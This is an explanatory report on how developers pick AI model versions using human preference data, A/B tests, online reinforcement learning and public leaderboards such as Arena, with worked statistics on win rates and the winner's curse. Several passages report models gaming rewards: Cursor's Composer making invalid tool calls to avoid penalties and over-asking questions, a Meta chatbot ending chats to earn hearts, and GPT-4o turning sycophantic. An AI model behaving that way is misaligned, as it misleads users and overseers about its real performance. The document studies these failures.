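# Choosing AI model versions by human preference, and the incentives of the people who rate them

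## What does it mean to choose a model version by human preference?

Choosing a model version by human preference means showing people answers from different versions of an AI model, asking which answers they like better, and keeping the version that wins more often. A model version is one trained state of a model that a developer could keep, release or discard. A rater is anyone whose preference counts, such as a paid annotator, an employee who tries the model before launch, a visitor to a public voting site, or a customer who clicks a thumbs-up. Chatbot developers rely on these judgements because much of what people want from a chatbot has no correct answer to check against. For example, most people who read two condolence letters will prefer one, even though neither can be marked right or wrong.

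### How one project produces many versions

The first stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the developer trains a neural network on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

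That further training is called post-training, and Lambert divides it into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning shows the model many questions with good answers to teach it the format. Preference fine-tuning uses judgements about which of several answers is best, and mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to define with rules. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and reinforces whatever led to correct solutions.

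Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known form of preference fine-tuning. People compare answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model. This is a second language model, altered to output a single number that should be higher for the answer people preferred. The main model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a reward model because annotators could not read everything the main model writes during training. But the reward model only approximates their judgments, and training the main model hard enough to raise its score will lead to answers that score well but that people do not like. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

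The model that training produces depends on settings that theory does not fix, such as the learning rate (how large a step each adjustment takes), and on the random numbers that order the training data. So teams train several times and compare the results. For one stage of Olmo 3 Think 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the team ran four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 graphics processors for 36 hours. It then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints, the states that developers save during training. Merging means averaging the weights of several checkpoints, which creates more candidates. Lambert recommends all of this but cautions that some of the gain from trying many runs is real and some comes from having more chances at a lucky score on a noisy test.

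Updating a commercial product also creates new model versions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Staff tested many small changes to the training process separately and combined the promising ones into a single candidate. They released five major updates in about a year, all under the same product name.

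### Why developers began to ask people

The older way to compare language models is the fixed test, a set list of questions with known answers. Fixed tests are cheap and anyone can repeat them, but they resemble only part of what people do with a chatbot. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) sorted the prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's models. About 57% were open-ended writing and brainstorming, while about 18% were classification and question answering, which public test sets handle well.

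The same paper introduced InstructGPT, one of the first general assistants trained on preferences. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt (a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons), and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model and then the assistant. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, a pretrained model of the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. The test prompts came from people already using early InstructGPT models, which could have favored InstructGPT, but the results changed little when Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts written for GPT-3. InstructGPT also beat two versions of GPT-3 trained on large collections of public test-style tasks, in 78% and 79% of comparisons, so training on those tasks was a poor substitute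 for training on what customers asked.

A month later, Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), in which crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked one of two answers at every turn. For about five weeks, the team used the new choices to retrain the reward model and the assistant roughly weekly, then gave workers the new versions, often several at once. The workers' choices supplied training data and also showed which version they preferred. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of 2022, it said it had used the InstructGPT method with slight differences in data collection.

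All those votes stayed inside companies. In April 2023 a group of researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they built it because fixed questions are rarely open-ended and can leak into the training data of later models, and because many complex tasks have no agreed correct answer. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena.

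Asking people which version they prefer has always been most justified for tasks where no program can check the answer, and the spread of verifiable rewards has made it clearer which tasks those are. A developer can count correct solutions to find out which version is better at algebra, but still needs someone to judge tone, tact and whether an answer has the right amount of detail.

### The four points at which preference selects

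Human preference can be used to choose among answers during training, among checkpoints, among candidates for release, and among versions that are already public. The raters differ from one stage to the next.

During training, raters choose between answers, and the raters are mostly paid. Bai and colleagues hired through two online work platforms and found early on that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. According to Lambert, professional workforces now supply the preference data for the most popular models, often in weekly batches under contract. AI models also do part of the judging. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company used reasoning models as reward models to score the style, personality and helpfulness of its chatbot Grok 4.1. Ordinary users can also influence training without knowing it. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users'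 thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each choice between answers changes the model's weights slightly, and every later version inherits those changes.

Developers tend to choose among checkpoints using automatic scores, which may or may not reflect human preference. Ouyang and colleagues used preference indirectly, picking the version of their instruction-tuned model that scored highest on the reward model. The conventional measure, the error in predicting held-out example answers, would have ruled that version out, because by that measure the model had begun to overfit after a single pass through the data. They trained for 16 passes anyway, because longer training raised both the reward-model score and the ratings from people.

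The Olmo 3 developers instead passed over the checkpoints that did best on chat benchmarks, in which an AI judge estimates what people would like, and chose one with better scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning. Human votes play little part in choosing between pretrained models, which do not yet hold conversations. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compares 22 merged checkpoints with an unmerged one on a set of benchmarks, and the developers kept the unmerged one. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how the team made three different merges at each checkpoint and chose the one with the best evaluation score.

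More people judge a version once it becomes a candidate for release. At OpenAI, experienced staff talk to each candidate in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". If a candidate looks good, the company runs an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen users. It then compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. xAI ran a similar test on a larger scale. From 1 to 14 November 2025, it sent a growing share of its live traffic to preliminary builds of Grok 4.1 and ran blind comparisons against the model then in service. Users preferred the new model 64.78% of the time. The public can also vote on unreleased versions that developers enter on Arena under code names.

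After a version is released, users' reactions help decide whether it stays in use. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. On 28 April it began replacing the update with the previous version, after early usage and user feedback showed that the model had become sycophantic, meaning prone to flattering and agreeing with people.

"Human preference" can mean the preference of paid contractors, users or in-house testers, and a version that pleases one group may not please the others. Contractors follow written instructions to judge answers to other people's prompts, so they have to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this guess may be wrong. Users judge answers to their own questions by whatever standard they like, and may not leave a rating. In-house testers know how the company wants the model to behave and look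 for departures from that behavior.

### From comparisons to a score

Most of this selection relies on pairwise comparisons, in which a rater judges which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Chiang and colleagues preferred this method to marks on a scale because it is difficult to hold thousands of strangers to one grading standard. This simpler method loses some information. The workers in Anthropic's project could indicate how strongly they preferred an answer, but Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the rest equal weight.

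A version's win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons that it wins. It means little without the name of the opponent. In the early Arena data, GPT-4 Turbo beat an older GPT-4 in 68% of their contests and the much smaller Mistral 7B in 90%. To put many versions on one scale, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each version a single score, s. On the scale that chess players know from their ratings, the chance that version A beats version B is

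P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((sB − sA)/400))

The formula assumes that every version has a positive strength, and that A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as 10^(s/400), where s is the version's score, gives the formula. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding 1,000 points to every version's score changes no predictions.

Two models with equal scores each win 50% of the time. If A leads by 10 points, it wins 1/(1 + 10^(−0.025)) = 1/1.944 of the time, or about 51.4%. A lead of 50 points gives about 57%. A win rate p corresponds to a gap of 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)) points. For Grok 4.1's 64.78%, the ratio of wins to losses is 0.6478/0.3522, or 1.84, and the gap is about 106 points. InstructGPT's 85% over GPT-3 corresponds to about 300 points.

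A company's announced lead is worth converting from points into a win rate. xAI reported that Grok 4.1 stood 31 points above the best model from any other developer on Arena, and called the margin "commanding". A 31-point lead means that Grok 4.1 should win about 54% of its comparisons with that model.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, ratios of wins to losses should multiply along a chain of opponents. GPT-4 Turbo beat the older GPT-4 by 68 to 32, a ratio of about 2.1, and the older GPT-4 beat Mistral 7B by 80 to 20, a ratio of 4. Multiplying these gives 8.5, which predicts that GPT-4 Turbo should beat Mistral 7B about 89% of the time. The observed figure was 90%. Other results fit less well. Mistral Medium beat Llama 2 13B in 73% of contests but the smaller Llama 2 7B in only 60%. These figures come from just 51 and 40 votes, so chance could easily account for the difference.

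Reward models normally use the same mathematics. The difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a person would prefer the first to the second, so an answer that scores one unit higher has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. Bai and colleagues convert one unit of reward into about 174 points on the chess scale. The reward scores used in training and the scores on a public ranking therefore estimate the same kind of quantity, though from different raters and prompts.

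A win rate doesn't show how preferences are divided among users. A win rate of 65% could mean that 65% of users always prefer the new version and the rest never do, or that every user prefers it on 65% of their prompts. In the first case, the change gives 35% of users a version they like less. Raters often disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63%, while chance agreement would be 50%. Voting theory's other methods for choosing between options when preferences are divided include the Borda count, which scores an option by how many others each voter ranks below it. Another method looks for a Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each rival in pairwise comparisons. These methods do not always pick the version with the highest Bradley–Terry score.

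## How do developers decide which version to release?

A win rate against the current model is only one of the results a company looks at before a release, and it is often the last to come in. OpenAI described its sequence of tests in May 2025, after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o.

### OpenAI's sequence of tests

OpenAI tests small training changes separately before merging them into a candidate, which shows what each change does but not how they interact. It came to think that several changes in its April 2025 update had together made the model more sycophantic, though each had seemed beneficial alone. The candidate also depends on how staff weight the reward signals, the scores that reinforcement learning trains the model to raise, and adding a signal reduces the influence of the others. Some signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec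 (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and others reflect whether users like the answers.

Developers first test a finished candidate with offline evaluations, which involve no users. The candidate answers sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and staff treat the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find it. Expert testers also do "vibe checks", looking for problems that the scores and a user test would both miss.

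OpenAI also runs safety evaluations, the only tests it described in May 2025 as able to block a launch. They mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, but also answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. For its most capable models, OpenAI also assessed whether a release could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and it had people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave. It measured hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception too, though more to track progress than to stop a release, and it had no launch test for sycophancy.

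If staff believe a candidate may be an improvement, they then A/B test it with a small share of users. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test or the win rate a candidate must reach. It also doesn't explain what staff would do if a candidate earned more thumbs-up but lost the side-by-side comparisons.

Outside safety, OpenAI's decision to release a version was a judgment call. Before the April 2025 update launched, some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but they had no veto. The offline scores were good, and OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test had reacted well.

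Users' choices had also helped to train GPT-4o, according to passages that ziyunli quotes from a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). ChatGPT showed users head-to-head comparisons millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on the results. Early versions that relied heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users liked the model anyway, and engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

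An A/B test is a weaker check on a model that was trained on users' choices. If users tend to choose flattering answers, that training will make the model more flattering, and the same tendency will help it win the test. The test can still catch a version that users dislike, but it is much worse at catching one they like for bad reasons.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has gone much further in connecting training to release. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trained the model on those key presses. At the time, Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day.

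Suppose that Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 0.25, so a model that maximizes reward will make no suggestion below that level. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

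Cursor's method needs fresh data from the version in training, so after each update Cursor has to release the new checkpoint to users and collect data for the next one. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. OpenAI, by contrast, releases a version at the end of training.

The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions per request as before, but were interrupted by fewer unwanted ones.

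By March 2026, Cursor was applying the approach to Composer, a model that works as a coding agent, reading files, running commands and editing code across a project. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the cycle. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, and Cursor turns billions of tokens (pieces of words) from these sessions into rewards. It uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights, tests the new checkpoint for serious regressions, and deploys it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints in a day. By comparison, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

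One of the tests is CursorBench. Its tasks come from real sessions by Cursor's own engineers, and each pairs a request with the code they eventually committed (Jain, 2026, *How we compare model quality in Cursor*). According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cursor built it after noticing that public benchmark scores no longer matched how developers received new models. Jackson and colleagues mention no hands-on expert testing within the five hours, which would leave little time for it.

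Cursor reported an A/B test of Composer 1.5 among people using Auto, the setting that lets the editor choose the model. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The company gave no sample size, margin of error or starting rates, so it is hard to tell how reliable these figures are.

Small gains in live A/B tests may reflect larger improvements than they suggest. In *Improving agent with semantic search* (2025), Jain and two colleagues tested a tool that lets a coding agent search code by meaning. The tool raised accuracy by an average of 12.5% on a set of questions with known answers. In a live A/B test with the same model in both groups, it raised the share of code that users kept by only 0.3% overall, and by 2.6% in projects with at least 1,000 files. The effect was diluted because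 many requests need no search. Compared with that 0.3%, a gain of 2.28% across ordinary traffic is substantial.

### How Composer gamed the reward

Tab earns zero for silence because silence is sometimes the best choice. With Composer, Cursor created similar ways to avoid a penalty by accident.

The first involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so these examples could never bring a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

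The second problem was harder to spot because the behavior is often good. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never discouraged asking too many. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Staff noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function.

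Users' objections protect against gaming only if they affect the reward, or if staff also monitor something besides the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live users makes gaming more likely but also harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done will object. That argument is only partly convincing, because Cursor was discarding the evidence of broken tool calls, so users' dislike of them could not have affected training.

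The two companies' methods also differ in how strongly users can shape the model. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an essay from late 2025, argues that such tests probably had not yet done much to shape how models behave, because a test used to decide whether to release an update provides only one bit of information per update. This seems right about release tests. But Cursor uses similar user behavior to adjust its model's weights every few hours, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' comparisons, so looking only at release tests understates users' influence.

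### What the different signals measure

Companies can ask users what they prefer or infer it from their behavior. These two signals differ in how many people provide them and how soon they arrive.

| Signal | What it measures | Who supplies it | When it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers a user likes better | Users who see a comparison and choose | At once | Whether the answer later proved right |
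| Thumbs and reactions | Pleasure or annoyance at one answer | A small minority | Usually at once | The views of everyone who didn't click |
| Acceptance | Whether a suggestion looks worth taking | Nearly everyone who sees one | Within seconds | Whether the suggestion worked |
| Edits kept | Whether code survives in the project | Nearly everyone whose agent edits code | After a set interval | Bugs that nobody has found yet |
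| Return visits | Whether people come back to the product | Every user | After days to months | Why they came back |

Reactions are so rare that even a large test can be inconclusive. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to an answer. About 0.1% of messages received one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of the chatbot that gave it no weight, moderate weight or high weight. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, the moderate version earned 9.7% more hearts than the baseline. On a million prompts, that is roughly 1,097 hearts against 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval for the increase from under 1% to about 19%. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent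 although one user can send many.

The version with the high weight earned 28% more hearts, a much clearer result, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and this model began ending conversations itself. The share of its answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye in every reply. Hearts became more common mainly in role-play, relationship support and companionship, so a version can earn more of them without getting better at most of what people use it for. The reward model also sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, since people seldom send a heart after a refusal.

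Han and colleagues nevertheless found a way to use hearts before a release. They had the reward model score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and found a correlation of 0.95 between the average scores and the changes in hearts recorded in A/B tests. They propose blocking any version that the reward model predicts will do worse, as long as separate checks cover helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction-following and safety. However, none of the ten versions had been directly optimized for hearts, which can lead to problems such as the repeated goodbyes.

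Acceptances are far more plentiful, but they reflect a first impression. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that learns from accepted suggestions in a similar way. The system counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, even if the user has just looked away to answer the phone.

Checking later what happened to the code gives a better idea of whether it was useful. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe Cursor's "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. This measure captures corrections that users make by hand without complaining. Cursor also has a language model read the user's next message. A user who moves on to the next feature is probably satisfied, while one who pastes in an error report probably isn't.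 Neither method requires users to rate anything, but careless programmers will keep bad code that careful ones would fix.

In March 2026, users typically responded to a Composer edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer jobs, but also more informative, because users will be judging a finished result. However, a single judgment on a long job is harder to learn from. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* (May 2026) notes that one attempt at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which makes it hard to tell which steps contributed to the result.

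Of these signals, return visits are the closest to what earns a company money. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company looks at whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, and cares less about time spent, since a short visit may mean the user got what they came for. In March 2026, an interviewer on BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026) asked Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product, to divide 100 points among the company's measures. Turley gave all 100 to long-term retention, meaning whether enough people still return after three months.

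That may be a sensible goal for a product, but it's a poor way to choose between two versions of a model. OpenAI releases a major update about every ten weeks, so the next version would be out before the three-month result for the last one. People also return for reasons unrelated to the model. Turley said that letting people use ChatGPT without logging in was among the biggest moments in its growth. An A/B test can separate the model's effect from such changes only if each group stays on its assigned version for all three months.

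Quicker signals are only a rough substitute for return visits. Han and colleagues counted a new user as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of being retained, and the same rise in thumbs-up with 5% higher odds. They controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who give more hearts may simply like chatbots more.

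Frequent use doesn't show that a product is doing people good. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more, but it's a good reason not to treat more use as evidence of more benefit.

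Different signals can push a model in opposite directions. The two Meta versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, because hearts tend to come at the end of a conversation. The essay on A/B testing warns that selecting for retention could lead to more follow-up questions, including unnecessary ones. Jain's answer for Cursor is to look for several signals moving the same way and to avoid optimizing any one of them.

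### What companies disclose

OpenAI's public statements since then show that user feedback still matters, but they don't explain how the company decides which version to release. According to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, chief executive Sam Altman called for "better use of user signals" in a memo reported in December 2025. Turley said in March 2026 that the company had methodically addressed user feedback in its 5.3 and 5.4 updates, but did not say what result a version needed before release.

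User feedback can also help choose the test questions. When OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT in May 2026, it reported that the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Here users identify where a model went wrong, and developers judge the new one by its accuracy. The figure may somewhat overstate the improvement, because people flag conversations in which an earlier model has already failed.

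There is less evidence about Google and Anthropic. The essay on A/B testing notes that people using Gemini sometimes report talking to an obviously different model, and that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, often asks users to rate it from 1 to 3. These observations suggest that both companies collect this kind of data, but they don't show how much it counts when the companies choose a version. The essay's claim that retention is probably the main measure is an inference. Han and colleagues recommend a release gate for Meta but don't report that Meta adopted one, and they redacted the rates behind their 0.95 correlation. Cursor hasn't published its full reward formula or how large a regression would stop it from releasing a checkpoint.

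## How far can a public leaderboard be trusted to pick the best version?

Companies disclose little about their own release tests, so people who want to compare models often turn to public rankings. The best known is Arena, where labs also test unreleased versions. Its scores are a good guide only when two models are far apart, and versions of the same model are often close.

### How Arena ranks models

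Arena hides the two models' names until the visitor has voted for one answer or called a tie. It counts only votes cast before the names appear, according to its *FAQ*. Since March 2026, the site has also converted 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two random models. It began counting those votes in May, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes and adjusts for the style of the answers. It first removes votes that could distort the result, such as votes on prompts meant to make a model reveal its name and votes from people who seem to choose arbitrarily. It also limits how many times the most common prompts can count. Tightening this limit in July 2025 removed about 10% of votes. In the converted chats, voters favored the answer on the left, and models did better if they came from the same lab as the model that had answered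 earlier in the conversation. Arena now estimates both biases and corrects for them.

Arena's rules as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, usually give public models equal chances of appearing, though new and leading models may appear more often. Arena offsets this by giving less weight to votes on common pairings. It can retire a model when the developer has a newer one in the same series, or when several companies offer cheaper and strictly better models.

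A lab can enter an unreleased model under a code name. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes, privately tells the lab the result and then removes the model, unless the lab withdraws it sooner. Labs may test several versions this way if Arena has capacity. Arena lists only models that the public can use, so outsiders don't see the scores of the versions that a lab discards.

### How many votes it takes to detect a small lead

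Suppose that version A is truly 10 points better than version B, so that it wins about 51.4% of their direct comparisons. A tester has to distinguish that from 50%. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and want at least an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting a real one. The number of votes needed is then

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (0.5144 − 0.5)² ≈ 9,500

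Here 1.96 is the cut-off for a 5% two-sided test in standard errors, 0.84 is the extra margin that gives 80% power, and 0.25 is the variance of one vote between equal opponents. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap in win rates, halving the lead quadruples the votes needed. Detecting a 5-point lead takes about 38,000 votes, a 20-point lead about 2,400, and a 50-point lead about 380. In practice a tester needs more, because some votes are ties and some people vote many times.

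A leaderboard is less efficient than a direct test for comparing two models. Arena estimates each model's score from contests with many opponents, so the difference between two scores includes the error in both. After n votes against well-matched opponents, a score has a standard error of roughly 347/√n points. That is 11 points at 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing, which makes the 95% confidence interval about 43 points wide. To detect a 10-point difference between two scores, Arena would need about 19,000 votes for each model. Detecting the 31-point lead that xAI announced for Grok 4.1 would take about 2,000 votes for each.

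A lab that wants to know whether a new version beats the old one should therefore compare them directly. Direct comparisons may also be more informative than the scores suggest. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that Arena votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

When the top models are nearly level, a handful of votes can determine which comes first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for small sets of votes whose removal would change a ranking. They couldn't test every possible set, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. Removing two of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena swapped the top two models,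 both preview versions of GPT-4. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

In the two votes, one of the GPT-4 versions lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have a large effect because a vote moves a Bradley–Terry score in proportion to the gap between the result and the predicted chance of winning. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score 19 times as much as a win raises it.

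Huang and colleagues looked for the worst case, and removing two votes at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. Still, their result shows that the top two models were practically tied. This sensitivity isn't limited to AI, since removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team in a similar ranking.

Other AI rankings held up better. Changing the leader took 18 of 10,501 votes in Arena's web-development ranking and 92 of 3,355 in MT-bench, which uses 80 prepared questions and expert raters. Huang and colleagues think MT-bench's raters and questions probably explain its stability. But MT-bench compared only six models, and wide gaps between them would also have made the ranking stable.

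### Why the best of many versions looks too good

A lab that tests several versions and keeps the highest scorer will usually overestimate how good it is, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Each measured score combines a version's true score with some luck, and the top scorer has probably been lucky.

Suppose a lab enters ten identical versions and Arena measures each with a standard error of 10 points, which takes about 1,200 votes per version. On average, the best score will be about 15 points too high, because the largest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With 27 versions, the gap is 2.0 standard deviations, or about 20 points. Increasing the number to 50 would raise it only to about 22 points. Collecting four times as many votes on each version halves the error.

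Real versions are rarely identical. If their true scores also follow a normal distribution, the winner's measured lead over the average of 27 versions is about 2.0 × √(spread² + error²), where the spread is the standard deviation of the true scores. The real share of that lead is spread²/(spread² + error²). With a standard error of 10 points, this gives:

| Spread of true scores | Winner's measured lead over the average | Real part | Luck |
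|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 points | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 points | 45 | 36 | 9 |

If the lab tests the winner again on new voters, its score will fall on average by the amount in the last column. The real part will remain however many people vote, but it shows only that Arena's voters prefer that version. They may prefer it because it is more accurate or because it flatters them, and more votes of the same kind won't show which.

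The winner's curse affects fixed tests too. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of the effect on 14 such tests, including SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, ranked all 173 models on each draw, and measured how far the top model's score on the draw exceeded its score on the full test. They then scaled the average excess down to estimate it for a 500-task test.

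The two models tied for first place scored 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues estimated was 0.9 percentage points too high. Developers raised the record on this test 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues checked their correction by choosing winners on half of a test's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. Averaged over the 14 tests, the correction reduced the error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

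On a fixed test, versions of one model answer the same questions and tend to make the same mistakes, so testing them gives fewer independent chances of a lucky score than testing the same number of unrelated models. Yang and Chen (2026) calculated in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 related versions require the same statistical threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly their scores are correlated. This reduction is probably smaller on Arena, where different voters judge each version on different prompts.

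Yang and Chen also examined 394 pairs of neighboring models from different developers on another public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. The higher model's lead passed an ordinary significance test in only three pairs, even without correcting for hidden versions. Most neighboring models there were therefore too close to show which was better, whether or not anyone had tested versions in secret.

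### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Arena, then called LMArena, of favoring a few large developers. They had examined about two million contests from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena and had noticed that one of them appeared less often than its rivals. Arena responded point by point in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Both sides had a stake in the outcome, but simple arithmetic settles some of their disagreements.

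Singh and colleagues examined contests collected between January and March 2025 and identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 that Google tested privately. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included Arena's separate ranking for models that read images. They found none from academic labs. They concluded that Arena had an unstated policy of letting preferred developers test many versions.

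LMArena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could take part. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But in the same response, LMArena promised to "explicitly state" in a future policy that every developer may test multiple versions. So the option may well have been open to everyone, but smaller labs had less chance of knowing about it. The count of 27 stands, since LMArena didn't dispute it.

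The gain from private testing is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues first reported that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation. Their revised analysis gives about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena fairly objected that the original figure depended on an arbitrary choice of how widely the simulated versions varied. The largest of 20 normal draws lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a 50-point gain implies that the measured scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. Vote noise would be far smaller than that after a few thousand votes, so most of the 50 points would come from finding a version that voters really liked more.

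LMArena estimated that picking the best of 50 tested versions gives it a boost of about 11 points after 3,000 votes, which falls towards zero as new votes arrive. The winner's curse would produce a similar boost. At 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6.3 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would look about 14 points too good. A boost of 11 points can move a version several places up the leaderboard, though LMArena called such effects minimal.

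In one of two small experiments on Arena, Singh and colleagues also entered the same checkpoint of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, under two names. It scored 1052 under one and 1069 under the other, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. Each interval extended about 21 points either way, and with that much uncertainty two identical models will typically score about 12 points apart. Even so, the 17-point gap shows how a lab could gain places by entering one model twice and keeping the better result.

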